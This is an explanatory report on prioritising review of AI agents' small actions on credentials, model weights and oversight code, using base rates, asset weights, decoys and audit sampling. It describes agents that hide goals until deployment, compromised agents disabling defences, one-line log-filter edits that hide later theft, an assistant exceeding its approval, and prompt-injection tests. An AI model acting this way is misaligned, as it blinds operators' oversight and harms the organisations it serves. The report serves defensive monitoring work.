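# Monitoring AI agents for small, ordinary-looking actions on critical assets

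## Why ordinary-looking actions on critical assets are hard to monitor

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to run commands, edit files, send messages and call other software services, often over many steps without a person approving each one. To do useful work, it needs access to an organisation's real systems, and some of that access is to critical assets, whose theft or alteration would do great harm. Organisations therefore record what their agents do and have people or software review the records. Almost all the recorded actions are harmless, and a very damaging one can be just as short and ordinary as the rest. Reviewers who have time to examine only a small share of the actions must decide which ones to open.

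*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and partner agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, breaks an agent down into a model, the tools and outside data it can reach, a memory and a way of planning. The model receives a goal, such as keeping a server's downtime low, reads the information the task calls for and picks an action. A tool carries out the action under the permissions the operator has given the agent. The model then receives the result and picks the next action. Some agents also start sub-agents to do parts of the task. Permissions limit the damage an agent can do. An agent with write access to every folder can delete any file in a single step, whether it has misread its task, followed a stranger's instruction or pursued its own aim.

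### What a monitor sees

A monitor examines the record of an agent's work and can raise an alert, block an action or let it pass. It may be a set of fixed rules, a statistical program, another AI model or a person. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend monitoring user prompts, tool calls, use of memory, and the model's internal reasoning, decisions and actions. In practice, coverage is less complete. The agencies warn that long chains of reasoning make logs very large and repetitive, that tools may take actions the operator doesn't record, and that agents can work faster than people can follow. One way to handle the volume is to have a cheap automatic detector scan everything and pass a small part to people or more expensive models. The review budget is the number of actions these reviewers can examine in a given time.

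Actions usually reach a reviewer because they are unusual by some measure. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) divides methods for finding attackers in computer logs into anomaly detection, which flags whatever is unusual for a given user or machine, and policy detection, which flags behaviour prohibited in advance. It quotes a list of anomalies from James P. Anderson's 1980 report: use outside normal hours, and abnormal frequency of use, volume of data or patterns of access to programs and data. An agent that deletes 40,000 files at once scores high on volume, but an agent that opens one configuration file among the hundreds it opens that day scores on none of these measures, and if its permissions cover the file, it breaks no rule either. This is a low-signature action, meaning one that looks ordinary by the monitor's usual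 measures, such as size, rarity or broken rules.

Normal behaviour is also harder to define for agents. They can work at any hour, and the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that an agent may act differently on two runs of the same prompt. A baseline loose enough to allow for this variation will also let through a good deal of misuse.

### Three critical assets and a small action on each

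A critical asset is something that would do great harm if it were stolen, changed or lost. Three such assets stand out for organisations that build or run AI agents.

Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that people and programs use to prove their identity to a service. Reading one takes a single command, which may return only a few dozen characters. Agents often have good reason to read credentials, because many tools do not work without them. But anyone with a copy can act as the owner, and the service's logs will show a trusted identity doing permitted things.

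Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with a full copy can run the model on their own machines, outside the developer's safeguards. A large model's weights fill very large files, so sending them all to an outside address at once would show up in network traffic. But copying one part to another internal folder looks like the file transfers that are a normal part of training and testing.

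Oversight code is the software that logs, filters, reviews or stops what agents do. A one-line change that makes a log filter drop every record from one folder can look like an attempt to reduce clutter. The change does no damage by itself, but it removes the evidence of anything an agent later does in that folder.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical scenario that comes close to this problem. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious employee asks it to apply a security patch on all machines and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. The agencies recommend that operators give agents no write access to logs and require a person to approve any request to delete them. With such controls, the monitor no longer has to catch some dangerous actions.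 The controls help less when the agent's job is to maintain the logging software, because the agent then has to be able to change that software.

### The agent as an insider

Security staff have long dealt with insiders, whose access is legitimate and whose harmful acts therefore resemble their normal work. *Defining Insider Threats*, from the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The threat is that an insider will use that access to do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly". The guide by Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021), from the CERT programme at Carnegie Mellon University, draws on more than 3,000 insider incidents. It defines an insider in terms of the organisation's critical assets, as an individual who has or had authorised access to them.

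Both definitions cover only people. *How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) defines an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and argues that the definition also works for AI if "person" is replaced with "entity". Martin and Mercer first suggested this in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute. MITRE, an American research organisation, includes data from "human employees and AI employees" in its insider-threat work. Rex Booth, the security chief of the software vendor SailPoint, also counts AI agents among insiders in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar*. CISA revised its insider guide in September 2026 but has not explicitly counted AI as an insider. Infosecurity Magazine reported that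 the guide's new material on AI covers the use of AI to manipulate or deceive. Under the broader definition, an insider is any person or system with legitimate access that could be used to do harm.

An outside attacker can turn an agent into an insider by taking it over. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a compromised agent that uses its access to take data out or disable defences while appearing to function normally. An agent can also cause harm without an attacker. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate drew attention to a news report about an AI assistant that had changed an Australian gym's booking system, without approval, to reserve classes outside the permitted period. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it. These were small actions taken to fulfil an ordinary request on a low-stakes system.

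*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds a more troubling case, the "agentic insider threat". This is an agent whose training has left it with goals that differ from its operator's, and which behaves correctly in every test before release and misbehaves only in use. The survey concludes that no test before release can detect such an agent. This follows from the definition, so it isn't evidence of how common such agents are, but it does mean that detecting them has to rely on monitoring during use. AI control is the study of how people can use a model safely when it may be working against its operator.

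Much of the practice for managing human insider threats depends on signs in a person's working life, such as grievances, stress or disruptive behaviour, and Gardner and colleagues devote several of their 22 recommended practices to these. Agents show no such signs, and Martin and Mercer think it is even harder to know what early warnings to look for in an AI than in a person. They also expect AI insiders to have access to far more information on average, because organisations deploy AI to process large volumes of it. An operator can, however, record an agent's work much more fully than an employer can record a person's. Without behavioural signs, monitoring has to rely mainly on the agent's actions, which are very numerous.

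### What a review is worth

Gardner and colleagues start from the premise that no organisation will ever have the funds to prevent every incident, and they define insider risk as the impact and likelihood of a threat. Impact and likelihood also enter into the value of reviewing a single action, together with a third factor:

value of a review = *p* × *L* × *d*

Here *p* is the chance that the action is harmful, *L* is the loss if it is, and *d* is the recall on review, which is the chance that a reviewer who examines a harmful action recognises it as harmful. The definition of insider risk has no counterpart to *d* because it measures only the danger, not a reviewer's ability to recognise it. If reviewers could never tell a malicious change from an honest one, reviewing such changes would have no value, however great the danger.

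The product is the average loss that a review prevents, if the review comes in time. An operator who learns of a stolen credential can cancel it, but nobody can retrieve model weights that have already left the company's machines. For a review that comes after the action, *L* should therefore count only the loss that can still be prevented. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners allow for this by advising operators to classify agent actions by reversibility as well as by potential impact and likelihood.

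A review is worth doing if *p* × *L* × *d* exceeds its cost in the same units. If the budget is too small for every review that passes this test, reviewers prevent the most loss by starting with the actions with the highest *p* × *L* × *d* per minute of review.

Suppose an agent's log contains two actions that each take a minute to check (the numbers here are invented). In one, the agent deleted a large batch of files from a scratch folder of temporary work. Bulk deletions are often mistakes, so the probability of harm, *p*, is 0.20. The folder holds little of value, so the potential loss, *L*, is 10. A wrong deletion is easy to recognise, so the chance that a reviewer would catch it, *d*, is 0.9. Reviewing the deletion is worth 0.20 × 10 × 0.9 = 1.8. In the other, the agent changed one line of a log filter. Nearly all such changes are legitimate, so *p* is only 0.001, but a malicious one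 could conceal a major theft, so *L* is 10,000. Reviewers would recognise a malicious change half the time, so *d* is 0.5. Reviewing the filter change is worth 0.001 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 5. Reviewers should therefore check the filter change first, even though the deletion is 200 times as likely to be harmful.

This ranking could easily change. If the chance that the filter change is harmful is ten times smaller, at 0.0001, its review is worth 0.5 and the deletion goes first. The two reviews are worth the same when *p* for the filter change is 0.00036, or about one harmful change in 2,800. To tell one in 1,000 from one in 10,000 by counting, an organisation would need a record of many thousands of filter changes and would have to know which were harmful, and few organisations can have such a record. Reviewing time can also reverse the order. If the filter change takes more than about 2.8 minutes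 to check, a minute spent on the deletion prevents more loss than a minute spent on the filter change. The figure of 10,000 is also a judgement, because it depends on an asset weight that the organisation has to set for itself. An asset weight is a number for how much harm could follow from misuse of an asset.

### Base rates and false alarms

Without other information about an action, a monitor's best estimate of *p* is the base rate, the share of all actions that are harmful. Suppose agents take a million actions and 10 are harmful. An automatic detector that flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones would produce 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones, so roughly one alert in 1,100 would be true. At five minutes per alert, a reviewer would need more than 800 hours to review them all.

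Axelsson worked through a similar case for an imaginary site with a couple of dozen users, which produced a million audit records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day that affected ten records each, or 20 records in a million. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be true. At 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be true. Missing some intrusions affected this share far less. At the lower false-alarm rate, 58% of alarms would still be true if the detector caught only 70% of intrusions. Axelsson doubted that real detectors could reach 1 in 100,000 while still catching at least half of the intrusions. He also believed that a low share of true alarms would quickly lead the security officer to ignore all of them. If he was right, false alarms both use up the review budget and reduce *d*, because a reviewer who has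 just dismissed several hundred false alerts is less likely to recognise the true one.

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a dilemma that arises when hackers are a tiny share of users. Acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. Pointing the same detector at a smaller set of actions in which harm is more common can ease this dilemma. Suppose that 2,000 of the million actions touch critical assets and that 5 of the 10 harmful actions are among them. On average, the detector now gives 4.5 true alerts and about 20 false ones. Nearly one alert in five is true, and a reviewer can read them all in about two hours. But the other 5 harmful actions, on less valuable assets, get no review.

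The table compares these two cases with two less favourable versions of the second.

| Actions scanned | Harmful actions among them | Share of harmful actions flagged | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000,000 | 10 | 90% | 9 | about 10,000 | 0.09% |
| 2,000 on critical assets | 5 | 90% | 4.5 | about 20 | 18% |
| The same 2,000, with a weaker detector | 5 | 20% | 1 | about 20 | 5% |
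| The same 2,000, with harmful actions spread evenly | 0.02 | 90% | 0.018 | about 20 | 0.09% |

The weaker detector is probably closer to the truth for low-signature actions, since by definition they do little to set off the usual measures. Even with that detector, about one alert in 21 is true, a far better ratio than in the full million. Spreading the harmful actions evenly makes alerts much less reliable than weakening the detector does. If harmful actions are no more common on critical assets than anywhere else, the 2,000 actions contain on average 0.02 harmful actions, and the alerts are as unreliable as in the full million. The whole improvement in the second row comes from assuming that half of the harmful actions fall within 0.2% of all actions. That is plausible for an agent or attacker trying to steal something, who needs credentials or weights to succeed. It is less plausible for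 honest mistakes, which can happen wherever agents work.

Losses can be concentrated on certain assets even when harmful actions are not. If one action in 100,000 is harmful on every kind of asset, and reviewers recognise harm equally well on all of them, a review is worth a thousand times more where the possible loss is 10,000 than where it is 10. But with a recall of 0.5, the review with the larger possible loss is worth only 0.00001 × 10,000 × 0.5 = 0.05, a hundredth of the figure for the log filter. If reading the action costs more than that, the review is not worthwhile, even on a critical asset.

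## How security guidance ranks assets, and what the ranks should measure

Organisations have long ranked their assets, usually to decide which systems to protect first rather than which actions to review. Those rankings are a natural source of asset weights, but a monitor cannot use most of them without changes.

### What the existing schemes rank by

US federal agencies follow *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (FIPS 199), published in 2004 by NIST, the US government's standards institute. For each type of information it holds, an agency separately rates the harm that would follow from disclosure, unauthorised change and loss of access. The rating is low if the harm to the organisation or to individuals would be limited, moderate if it would be serious, and high if it would be severe. In one of NIST's examples, managers at a power plant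 decide that disclosing live sensor readings would do no harm, but they rate the impact of false or missing readings as high. A system that holds several types of information takes the highest rating among them.

FIPS ratings rank assets but don't measure how much worse a loss on one would be than a loss on another, and the value of a review depends on that difference. In the earlier example, the log-filter change took priority over the bulk deletion because its possible loss was 10,000, compared with 10 for the deletion. If a monitor instead scores low impact as 1 and high impact as 3, reviewing the deletion is worth 0.18 and reviewing the filter change 0.0015, so the deletion goes first. An organisation that uses FIPS ratings to prioritise reviews therefore has to decide how many low-impact losses equal one high-impact loss. It should also use the rating of the particular information affected,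 because the highest-rating rule gives a temporary file the same rank as the most sensitive database on the machine.

Agencies also keep a shorter list of high value assets. The programme began in 2015, and CISA's *High Value Asset Program Management Office* now coordinates security assessments of the listed systems. In *Strengthening the Cybersecurity of Federal Agencies*, a memorandum he wrote as White House budget director, Mulvaney (2018) set out three grounds for listing a system: its information is of high value to the government or its adversaries, the agency could not perform its essential functions without it, or it plays a critical part in keeping the civilian government secure. The third ground could cover oversight code.

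NIST's glossary entry *High-Value Asset* gives one definition based on what interests adversaries and another based on the damage to the owner. The two can rank the same asset differently. For example, a thief might badly want a list of email addresses whose loss would do the owner little harm. When an organisation estimates the value of a review, an attacker's interest belongs in the probability of harm, and including it in the asset weight as well counts it twice.

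Crown jewels analysis, a method from MITRE, ranks assets by what their failure would do to an organisation's mission. *Crown Jewels Analysis (CJA) for Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (Kertzner, Carter and Hahn, 2022) describes a map with four layers: the mission's objectives, the tasks that serve them, the system functions behind the tasks, and the devices behind the functions. Experts weight each link by how badly losing the lower item would affect the upper one, from total failure to negligible loss. Analysts can then simulate a device's failure and follow its effects up the map. In one example, a gateway between an electricity supplier's control equipment and its ordinary computers fails, and operators can no longer monitor distribution, which could make the supply less safe.

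Dull equipment can rank high on the map if much else depends on it. Each rank is based on the judgement of the experts who filled in the map. MITRE (2021) reported more than 12 years of active use, which suggests that organisations find the method practical. However, Kertzner and colleagues do not compare organisations that used it with ones that did not.

Gardner and colleagues suggest measuring how long an asset takes to restore, the loss if it fails, the effect on the mission and customers, the probability of failure, and how often people use the data. They warn that stakeholders often name the asset they control as the most critical one. To counter this, they recommend having a group compare assets two at a time, give each a numerical rating and add up the ratings. The measures come from a 2004 source, and some suit breakdowns better than misuse. Time to restore, for instance, makes oversight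 code look unimportant, because an engineer can put back a deleted line in minutes.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, focuses on one of an AI developer's assets, the model's weights. They are the product of all the money spent on training, reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has them needs little beyond computing power and the model's architecture to run the model without restrictions. RAND also chose weights because they are easier to protect than the architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorise. Ease of protection is a good reason to spend money on securing weights, but it doesn't affect how much harm a theft would do.

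RAND's report covers 38 kinds of attack and defines five security levels, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The levels grade defences by the strength of the attacker they should stop, so they help a developer that has already decided how much its weights matter. RAND's feasibility score for each attack is a rough average of opinions from the 32 experts it interviewed. The experts sometimes disagreed significantly, and most commented on only a minority of the attacks.

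Later work has extended this approach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) covers the highest level, which should plausibly stop top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) reported that NIST released a draft analysis of threats to AI data centres in August 2026. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) deals with the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems. These are spread across code, documents, messages, experimental systems and people's heads, so no list of files can fully capture them, and an employee can reveal one in a brief conversation.

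### Weight that comes from other assets

A list of valuable objects can mislead, even when the assets are plainly files. A password is valuable only for what it gives access to, and a log filter matters because it helps expose harm.

NIST deals with credentials in a footnote to FIPS 199. Password files and information for managing cryptographic keys need protection at the level of the most sensitive user information on the system. This is a sensible minimum. It can still be too low, because one credential may open several systems or lead to further credentials. A fuller estimate adds up everything within reach:

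weight of a credential = *q*₁ × *L*₁ + *q*₂ × *L*₂ + …

Each *L* is the loss from misuse of one asset, and each *q* is the chance that someone with the credential could get to that asset. Suppose a token opens a customer database (*L* = 2,000) and a store of keys, one of which gives access to model weights (*L* = 10,000). If the holder is certain to reach the database and has an even chance of reaching the model weights, the token's weight is 2,000 + 0.5 × 10,000 = 7,000. Counting only the database would give 2,000. The sum should count each asset once, however many routes lead to it. The sum is too high if a thief could exploit only one of the assets before the owner cancels the token.

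A credential can have a high asset weight even when any one read of it is very unlikely to be harmful. In *When AI agents look like attackers*, the security company Sophos examined a week of alerts from June 2026 on customers' Windows machines where AI coding agents were running. Rules against credential access accounted for 56.2% of the blocked activity, measured by the number of machines affected. In one case, an agent's browser tool was decrypting saved browser data. Sophos judged this almost certainly benign but still thought it was right to block it. The figures come from a short first look and do not measure what share of credential reads are harmful, but they show that agents doing ordinary work access credentials often enough to trigger rules written for attackers.

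Existing schemes are weaker at ranking oversight code. NIST excluded running programs from the FIPS ratings for simplicity, assuming that the information on a system already indicates the worst case. But a log filter may run on a server that holds only routine records, even though it can reveal theft elsewhere. Ranking by mission failure can also miss the filter's importance, because a business may operate normally for months while the filter is broken.

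The weight of a change to oversight code is the expected increase in undetected harm that it causes. Suppose a monitor has a 0.8 chance of detecting, in time to stop it, an activity that could cause a loss of 5,000. If someone changes a line of code and that chance falls to 0.1, the expected loss rises from 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,000 to 0.9 × 5,000 = 4,500. The weight of the change is the difference, 3,500.

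This figure assumes that the harmful activity follows. That is reasonable when someone disables a filter in order to steal, but much less so when an engineer breaks it by accident. If there is a 1 in 50 chance that anybody attempts the theft before the engineer finds the mistake, the accident has a weight of 3,500 ÷ 50 = 70. The weight also falls, from 3,500 to 0.2 × 5,000 = 1,000, if other logs would still give a 0.6 chance of detection after the change. If many systems depend on the same filter, its weight has to include the undetected harm on all of them.

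### Reading, changing and undoing

An asset needs more than one weight, because reading it and changing it can do very different amounts of harm. The separate FIPS ratings for disclosure and modification already allow for this. In *AZALIA*, Bishop, Gates and colleagues propose, but do not test, a design that applies the same idea to monitoring insiders. They pair each resource with a way of using it, such as reading a desktop computer or writing to a printer, and group the pairs into domains such as the executives' email. They rank the domains by value to the business and prioritize monitoring the people who can reach the most valuable ones. In their invented example, a junior administrator with unusual access is a higher priority for monitoring than a senior one without it.

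For the three critical assets considered here, the differences are roughly as follows.

| Asset | Harm from reading or copying | Harm from changing | What the operator can and cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credentials | High: the reader can act as the owner | Usually a loss of access | Can cancel the credential, but cannot recover data already taken |
| Model weights | High: a thief can run a full copy without safeguards | High if the change alters a model in use | Can restore a clean version, but cannot retrieve a stolen copy |
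| Oversight code | Lower: the reader learns what the monitor looks for | High: later harm may go unseen | Can restore the code, but cannot recreate records that it never kept |

RAND's framework covers only the theft, copying or imitation of weights. RAND acknowledged that tampering also matters but left it out, so a developer that relies on the framework alone has no guidance on write access.

The last column affects how much loss a review can still prevent and how a monitor should treat actions that take only part of an asset. For example, a model's weights might be stored in 100 files, with an asset weight of 10,000 for the whole set. Until a thief has enough files to run the model, stopping the theft prevents nearly the whole loss. If copying one file is a step in a theft, its review should therefore carry a weight close to the full 10,000, rather than the 100 it would get if the total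 were divided among the files.

### Assets ranked too low, and ranks that go stale

Gardner and colleagues describe a night security guard at a hospital who also led a hacking group. She used her key to reach the computer that controlled the heating and air conditioning, which was in a locked room outside the better-protected server room. She also got into a computer at a nurses' station that was connected to all the hospital's other computers. Her interference destabilized the air conditioning and eventually caused a one-hour outage, which could have harmed patients or spoiled temperature-sensitive drugs. Gardner and colleagues think the hospital could have prevented this type of attack with extra layers of protection if it had fully understood how a compromised workstation could affect its other systems.

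One case cannot show how often this happens, but Kertzner and colleagues give a reason to expect it. Knowledge of what depends on what is usually split among many people, and often no one person or organisation understands all of it. An owner may also leave out harm to others. RAND points out that one security team's idiosyncratic view could have consequences far beyond its own company. In the US government's programme, Mulvaney gave the budget office and the Department of Homeland Security the power to designate high value assets at other agencies on national security grounds. Private AI developers could similarly ask outsiders to check their lists.

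If an asset is ranked too high, reviewers waste time on it but will probably notice that they keep finding nothing. A rank that is too low is harder to discover because few people look at the asset. Some low-ranked assets are therefore worth reviewing even when the expected loss on each is small.

Ranks also go out of date. Gardner and colleagues recommend a complete review of the inventory once or twice a year, with spot checks every month or quarter. That schedule may suit buildings and servers, but an administrator can widen a token's permissions in seconds, which immediately changes the token's importance. An asset can also lose its importance. RAND observes that guarding particular copies of a model's weights no longer has any value once the developer publishes them.

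Official guidance can lag in the same way. In January 2024, NIST asked for comments on a new draft of its *Guide for Mapping Types of Information and Systems to Security Categories* (2024), which helps agencies assign FIPS ratings. In April 2026, NIST was still releasing material from the older Revision 1 as a dataset, according to slides for its *Federal Cybersecurity and Privacy Professionals Forum* (2026).

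Software can do part of the updating by recalculating the weight a credential derives from other assets whenever the permission records change. Someone still has to supply the value of those assets, and Bishop and colleagues described how to value information automatically as an open research question.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential is a fake credential with no legitimate use, placed so that any use of it raises an alert. It gives access to nothing, so misusing it causes no loss and its asset weight is zero. It is useful because any use of it raises the estimated probability that the agent is harmful, which makes that agent's other actions more worth reviewing.

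The rise in probability after a touch depends mostly on how often harmless agents touch the decoy. Suppose that 1 agent run in 100,000 is harmful, that harmful agents touch the decoy 10% of the time, and that harmless ones touch it 0.001% of the time. In a million runs, 1 of the 10 harmful runs and about 10 harmless runs touch the decoy, so a single touch raises the chance that a run is harmful from 0.001% to about 9%. If harmless agents explore widely and touch the decoy 0.1% of the time, about 1,000 harmless runs touch it, and a touch raises the chance to only about 0.1%. In both cases 90% of the harmful agents never touch the decoy, so an untouched decoy barely lowers the chance that a run is harmful.

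*Honeypots for AI Agents*, a post by a network security practitioner, warns that a well-behaved agent with a developer's full permissions may read credential files while gathering context for a task. An alert on use of the false key, such as a login attempt, should therefore produce fewer false alarms than an alert on reading the file. But it comes later and misses an agent that only copies the file.

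Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, tested decoys on small AI models acting as attackers against a mock records service. In the first test, the service also leaked a genuine key. In both sessions with decoys, the model took the genuine key, exported the records and never requested a decoy. Ghifiardi then ran 60 sessions with a second model. It exported the records in all 20 sessions with the leak open and in none of the 20 with it closed. In the last 20, he put a decoy key where the leak had been. The model again exported nothing, and in 19 of those sessions it used the decoy and the system cut it off. Closing the leak was enough to stop the exports, so the decoy added detection but no measurable prevention. The instructions told the model which routes to try, so the detection rate would probably be lower if an agent had to find the decoy itself.

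Ghifiardi also ran groups of attacking agents with one legitimate agent. In one group, the legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but used the decoy instead, and the system revoked its access. In another, the legitimate agent saw the decoy and left it alone. The first case contradicts the usual assumption that only attackers touch decoys, but there are far too few cases to estimate a rate.

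In *AgentShield*, Rassul and Rashid (2026) put fake tools and fake credentials in agents' working environments, along with lists of approved values for things such as bank accounts and email addresses. They then exposed the agents to hostile instructions hidden in the data the agents read. The combined system raised an alarm for 117 of 129 successful attacks on one commercial model and all 125 on another. Most alarms came from the lists of approved values rather than the fake tools or credentials. The fake credentials caught attacks aimed at stealing credentials, but they caught nothing in the standard tests because the agents never browsed the files that contained them.

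The system raised no false alarms in 485 harmless runs on one model, which shows with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate is below about 0.79%. At that upper limit, if 10% of harmful agents touch a decoy, a touch would raise the chance that an agent is harmful from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 8,000. An operator would need about 300,000 independent harmless runs without a touch to show that harmless agents touch a decoy less than 0.001% of the time.

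The largest set of results comes from the security company Horizon3.ai. *Hacking the Hackers* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Prinos, Brush and Denton gave 21 AI models 174 sets of information about possible targets and asked what they would attack. The models chose the bait 78.5% of the time. In an earlier study, 47 people who test security by attacking systems had chosen it 37% of the time. Even when a model's reasoning identified a trap, the model attacked it in 73% of cases. Decoys also made the human testers target real weaknesses 22% less, but had no such effect on the models. The models were answering set questions and had been asked to attack, so their results cannot be used as the touch rate for an agent that does harm in the course of other work. Similarly, the human results cannot be used as the touch rate for employees.

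*PHANTOM* (2026) argues for decoys that fit the organisation, since a skilled attacker may recognise a credential made from a generic template. The models in the Horizon3.ai experiment took obvious credentials 83–100% of the time, which suggests that realism matters less for them. Realism may even make a decoy less useful, because a helpful agent might try a convincing key in a sensible place. Rassul and Rashid gave their fake tools blatantly malicious names so that no agent doing honest work would call one by accident.

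## Audit theory: sampling actions in proportion to what they touch

Asset weights show where losses would be largest, but not how a monitor should divide its reviews. Reviewers who always start with actions on the highest-weighted assets learn nothing about other actions, while reviewers who pick uniformly at random spend nearly all their time on actions that could do little harm. Financial auditors have the same problem because a company's accounts hold far more entries than anyone can check, and the entries differ greatly in size. Many auditors use monetary-unit sampling, which makes the chance of checking an entry proportional to the amount of money it records.

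### How monetary-unit sampling works

The National Academies' *Statistical Models and Analyses in Auditing* traces the method to work by van Heerden in 1961 and by Kenneth Stringer, of the accounting firm Deloitte, Haskins & Sells, in 1963. Errors in accounts can be so rare that a sample contains none. The usual formula for a margin of error is based on the spread of the errors in the sample, so a clean sample gives a margin of zero, as if the accounts had been proven perfect. Stringer wanted a sensible upper limit on the total error even when the sample was clean. A monitor of AI agents also needs such a limit, since nearly all of its reviews will find nothing.

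Auditors still use the method. In June 2026 the US government's audit office revised its examples of the method in GAO's *Financial Audit Manual Volume 1* (2026), and the professional institute of American accountants covers it in AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (2025). An older edition of that guide, AICPA's *Audit Sampling* (1992), sets out the steps. The auditor keeps a running total of the entries in order. He picks a random dollar near the start, then picks further dollars at a fixed distance called the sampling interval. With an interval of $5,000 and a start at the 2,000th dollar, he picks the 2,000th, the 7,000th, the 12,000th and so on. He then checks each entry that contains a picked dollar. At this interval, he has a 50% chance of checking an entry of $2,500 and always checks an entry of $5,000 or more, because it must contain a picked dollar.

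Auditing rules also support this certainty selection. The PCAOB, the US regulator for company audits, instructs auditors in its sampling standard, *AS 2315*, to examine every item for which they cannot justify the risk of sampling. The standard's example is an item whose error could by itself reach the tolerable misstatement, the largest total error the auditor can accept.

The upper limit for a clean sample comes from a short calculation. Suppose that a share *f* of all the dollars is wrong. One randomly picked dollar is sound with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* picked dollars are all sound with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−*nf*) when *f* is small. That probability drops to 5% when *nf* is about 3. If *n* picks turn up no error, the auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the share of wrong dollars is at most 3/*n*. In money:

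upper limit on total error = 3 × total recorded amount ÷ *n* = 3 × sampling interval

The 95% means that if the true error were above the limit, a clean sample would turn up less than one time in 20. An auditor who will accept a 14% risk of missing such an error can use a factor of 2, and one who will accept 37% can use 1. The PCAOB gives an example with the same arithmetic for checks on whether staff followed a procedure. An auditor who finds no lapses in 60 items may conclude that the true rate is probably not above 5%, which is 3 ÷ 60.

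Auditors usually start with the error they can tolerate and calculate how many items to check. In one of the AICPA's examples, a tolerable error of $15,000 gives a sampling interval of $5,000, so accounts totaling $500,000 need 100 picks. A monitor with a fixed review budget has to start with the number of reviews and calculate the tolerable error they can support.

### A day's log with 300 reviews

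Suppose that agents take 10,000 actions in a day and reviewers can examine 300 of them. The counts and asset weights below are invented.

| Kind of action | Number | Weight of each | Total weight | Reviews if uniform | Reviews if weighted | Chance of review if weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch files | 9,000 | 1 | 9,000 | 270 | 100 | 1.1% |
| Shared code | 900 | 10 | 9,000 | 27 | 100 | 11% |
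| Critical assets | 100 | 500 | 50,000 | 3 | 100 | 100% |

For the weighted plan, the monitor divides the total weight of 68,000 by 300, which gives an interval of about 227. Every critical action weighs more than that, so reviewers check all 100. The monitor spreads the other 200 reviews over the remaining weight of 18,000, which gives a new interval of 90. A scratch action then has a 1 in 90 chance of review, and a shared-code action has a 10 in 90 chance.

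If reviewers find nothing harmful under uniform sampling, they can rule out almost nothing about the critical assets. They would expect to open only about 3 critical actions in 300 reviews, and even if 98 of the 100 critical actions were harmful, they would miss all of them about one time in 20. Under weighted sampling, assuming for now that reviewers recognise every harmful action they open, finding nothing means that no critical action was harmful. It also means, with 95% confidence, that harmful actions outside the critical group have a total weight of at most about 3 × 18,000 ÷ 200 = 270, which could be 27 shared-code actions or 270 scratch actions.

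Spending 100 reviews on scratch files while 800 shared-code actions go unread can be worthwhile, and *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (Shekhar, Xu and colleagues, 2023) explains when. An auditor who insists on complete certainty does best to work down from the largest entry until the remainder is too small to matter. Reviewers working this way would have to open 9,730 of the 10,000 actions to be certain that no more than 270 of harmful weight remained. An auditor who accepts a small chance of being wrong can sample at random and stop far earlier. The saving comes entirely from the randomness, because if reviewers instead used their 200 spare reviews on the 200 shared-code actions at the top of the list, they could conclude nothing about the remaining weight of 16,000.

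A limit on the total still gives little assurance about any single action. Under the weighted plan, one harmful shared-code action has an 89% chance of escaping review. Auditors can accept this because many small errors do not mislead the readers of a company's accounts. In monitoring, this risk is acceptable only where one harmful action would be tolerable. The main reason to put an asset in the group that reviewers check completely is that a single harmful action on it would be intolerable.

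The group of critical actions has to stay small. If the same agents took 1,000 critical actions a day instead of 100, the total weight would be 518,000 and the interval about 1,727, so each critical action would have only a 29% chance of review. Agents that routinely read credentials could easily take that many. The operator would then have to find more reviewers, remove permissions that agents don't need, or rank the critical actions more finely.

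Accounting data give some support to weighting by value. In data sets described in the National Academies' report, the median error rate was 2.4% of entries for money owed by customers and 15.4% for inventory. Larger entries were more likely to be wrong and can contain larger errors, but the average size of an error did not appear to depend on the size of the entry. These data sets came from accounts with unusually many errors, and a survey of audit practice at one large firm found that most errors were honest mistakes, so the data are poor evidence about where someone would deliberately do harm.

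### When a review does find something

Under weighted sampling, a harmful action found in the sample also represents actions that reviewers did not open. If they find one wholly harmful action among the 200 sampled, the best estimate of harmful weight outside the critical group is one full interval, or 90, whether the action touched shared code or a scratch file. The AICPA's factor rises from 3 for no errors to 4.75 for one, which raises the upper limit from 270 to about 428. With two errors, the factor is 6.3 and the limit is 567. A harmful action in the critical group adds only its own weight, because reviewers opened every action in that group.

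Shekhar and colleagues generalise this step. They divide the weight of each error by the chance the auditor had of selecting that entry, which lets the auditor change those chances as the audit goes on. Their limits also remain valid no matter when the auditor stops. The method is designed to use an AI system that predicts which entries are wrong, even when nobody knows how accurate it will be on a new company's books. Good predictions can steer the sampling so that the auditor needs fewer manual checks, and the method gradually stops relying on predictions that are unrelated to the real errors.

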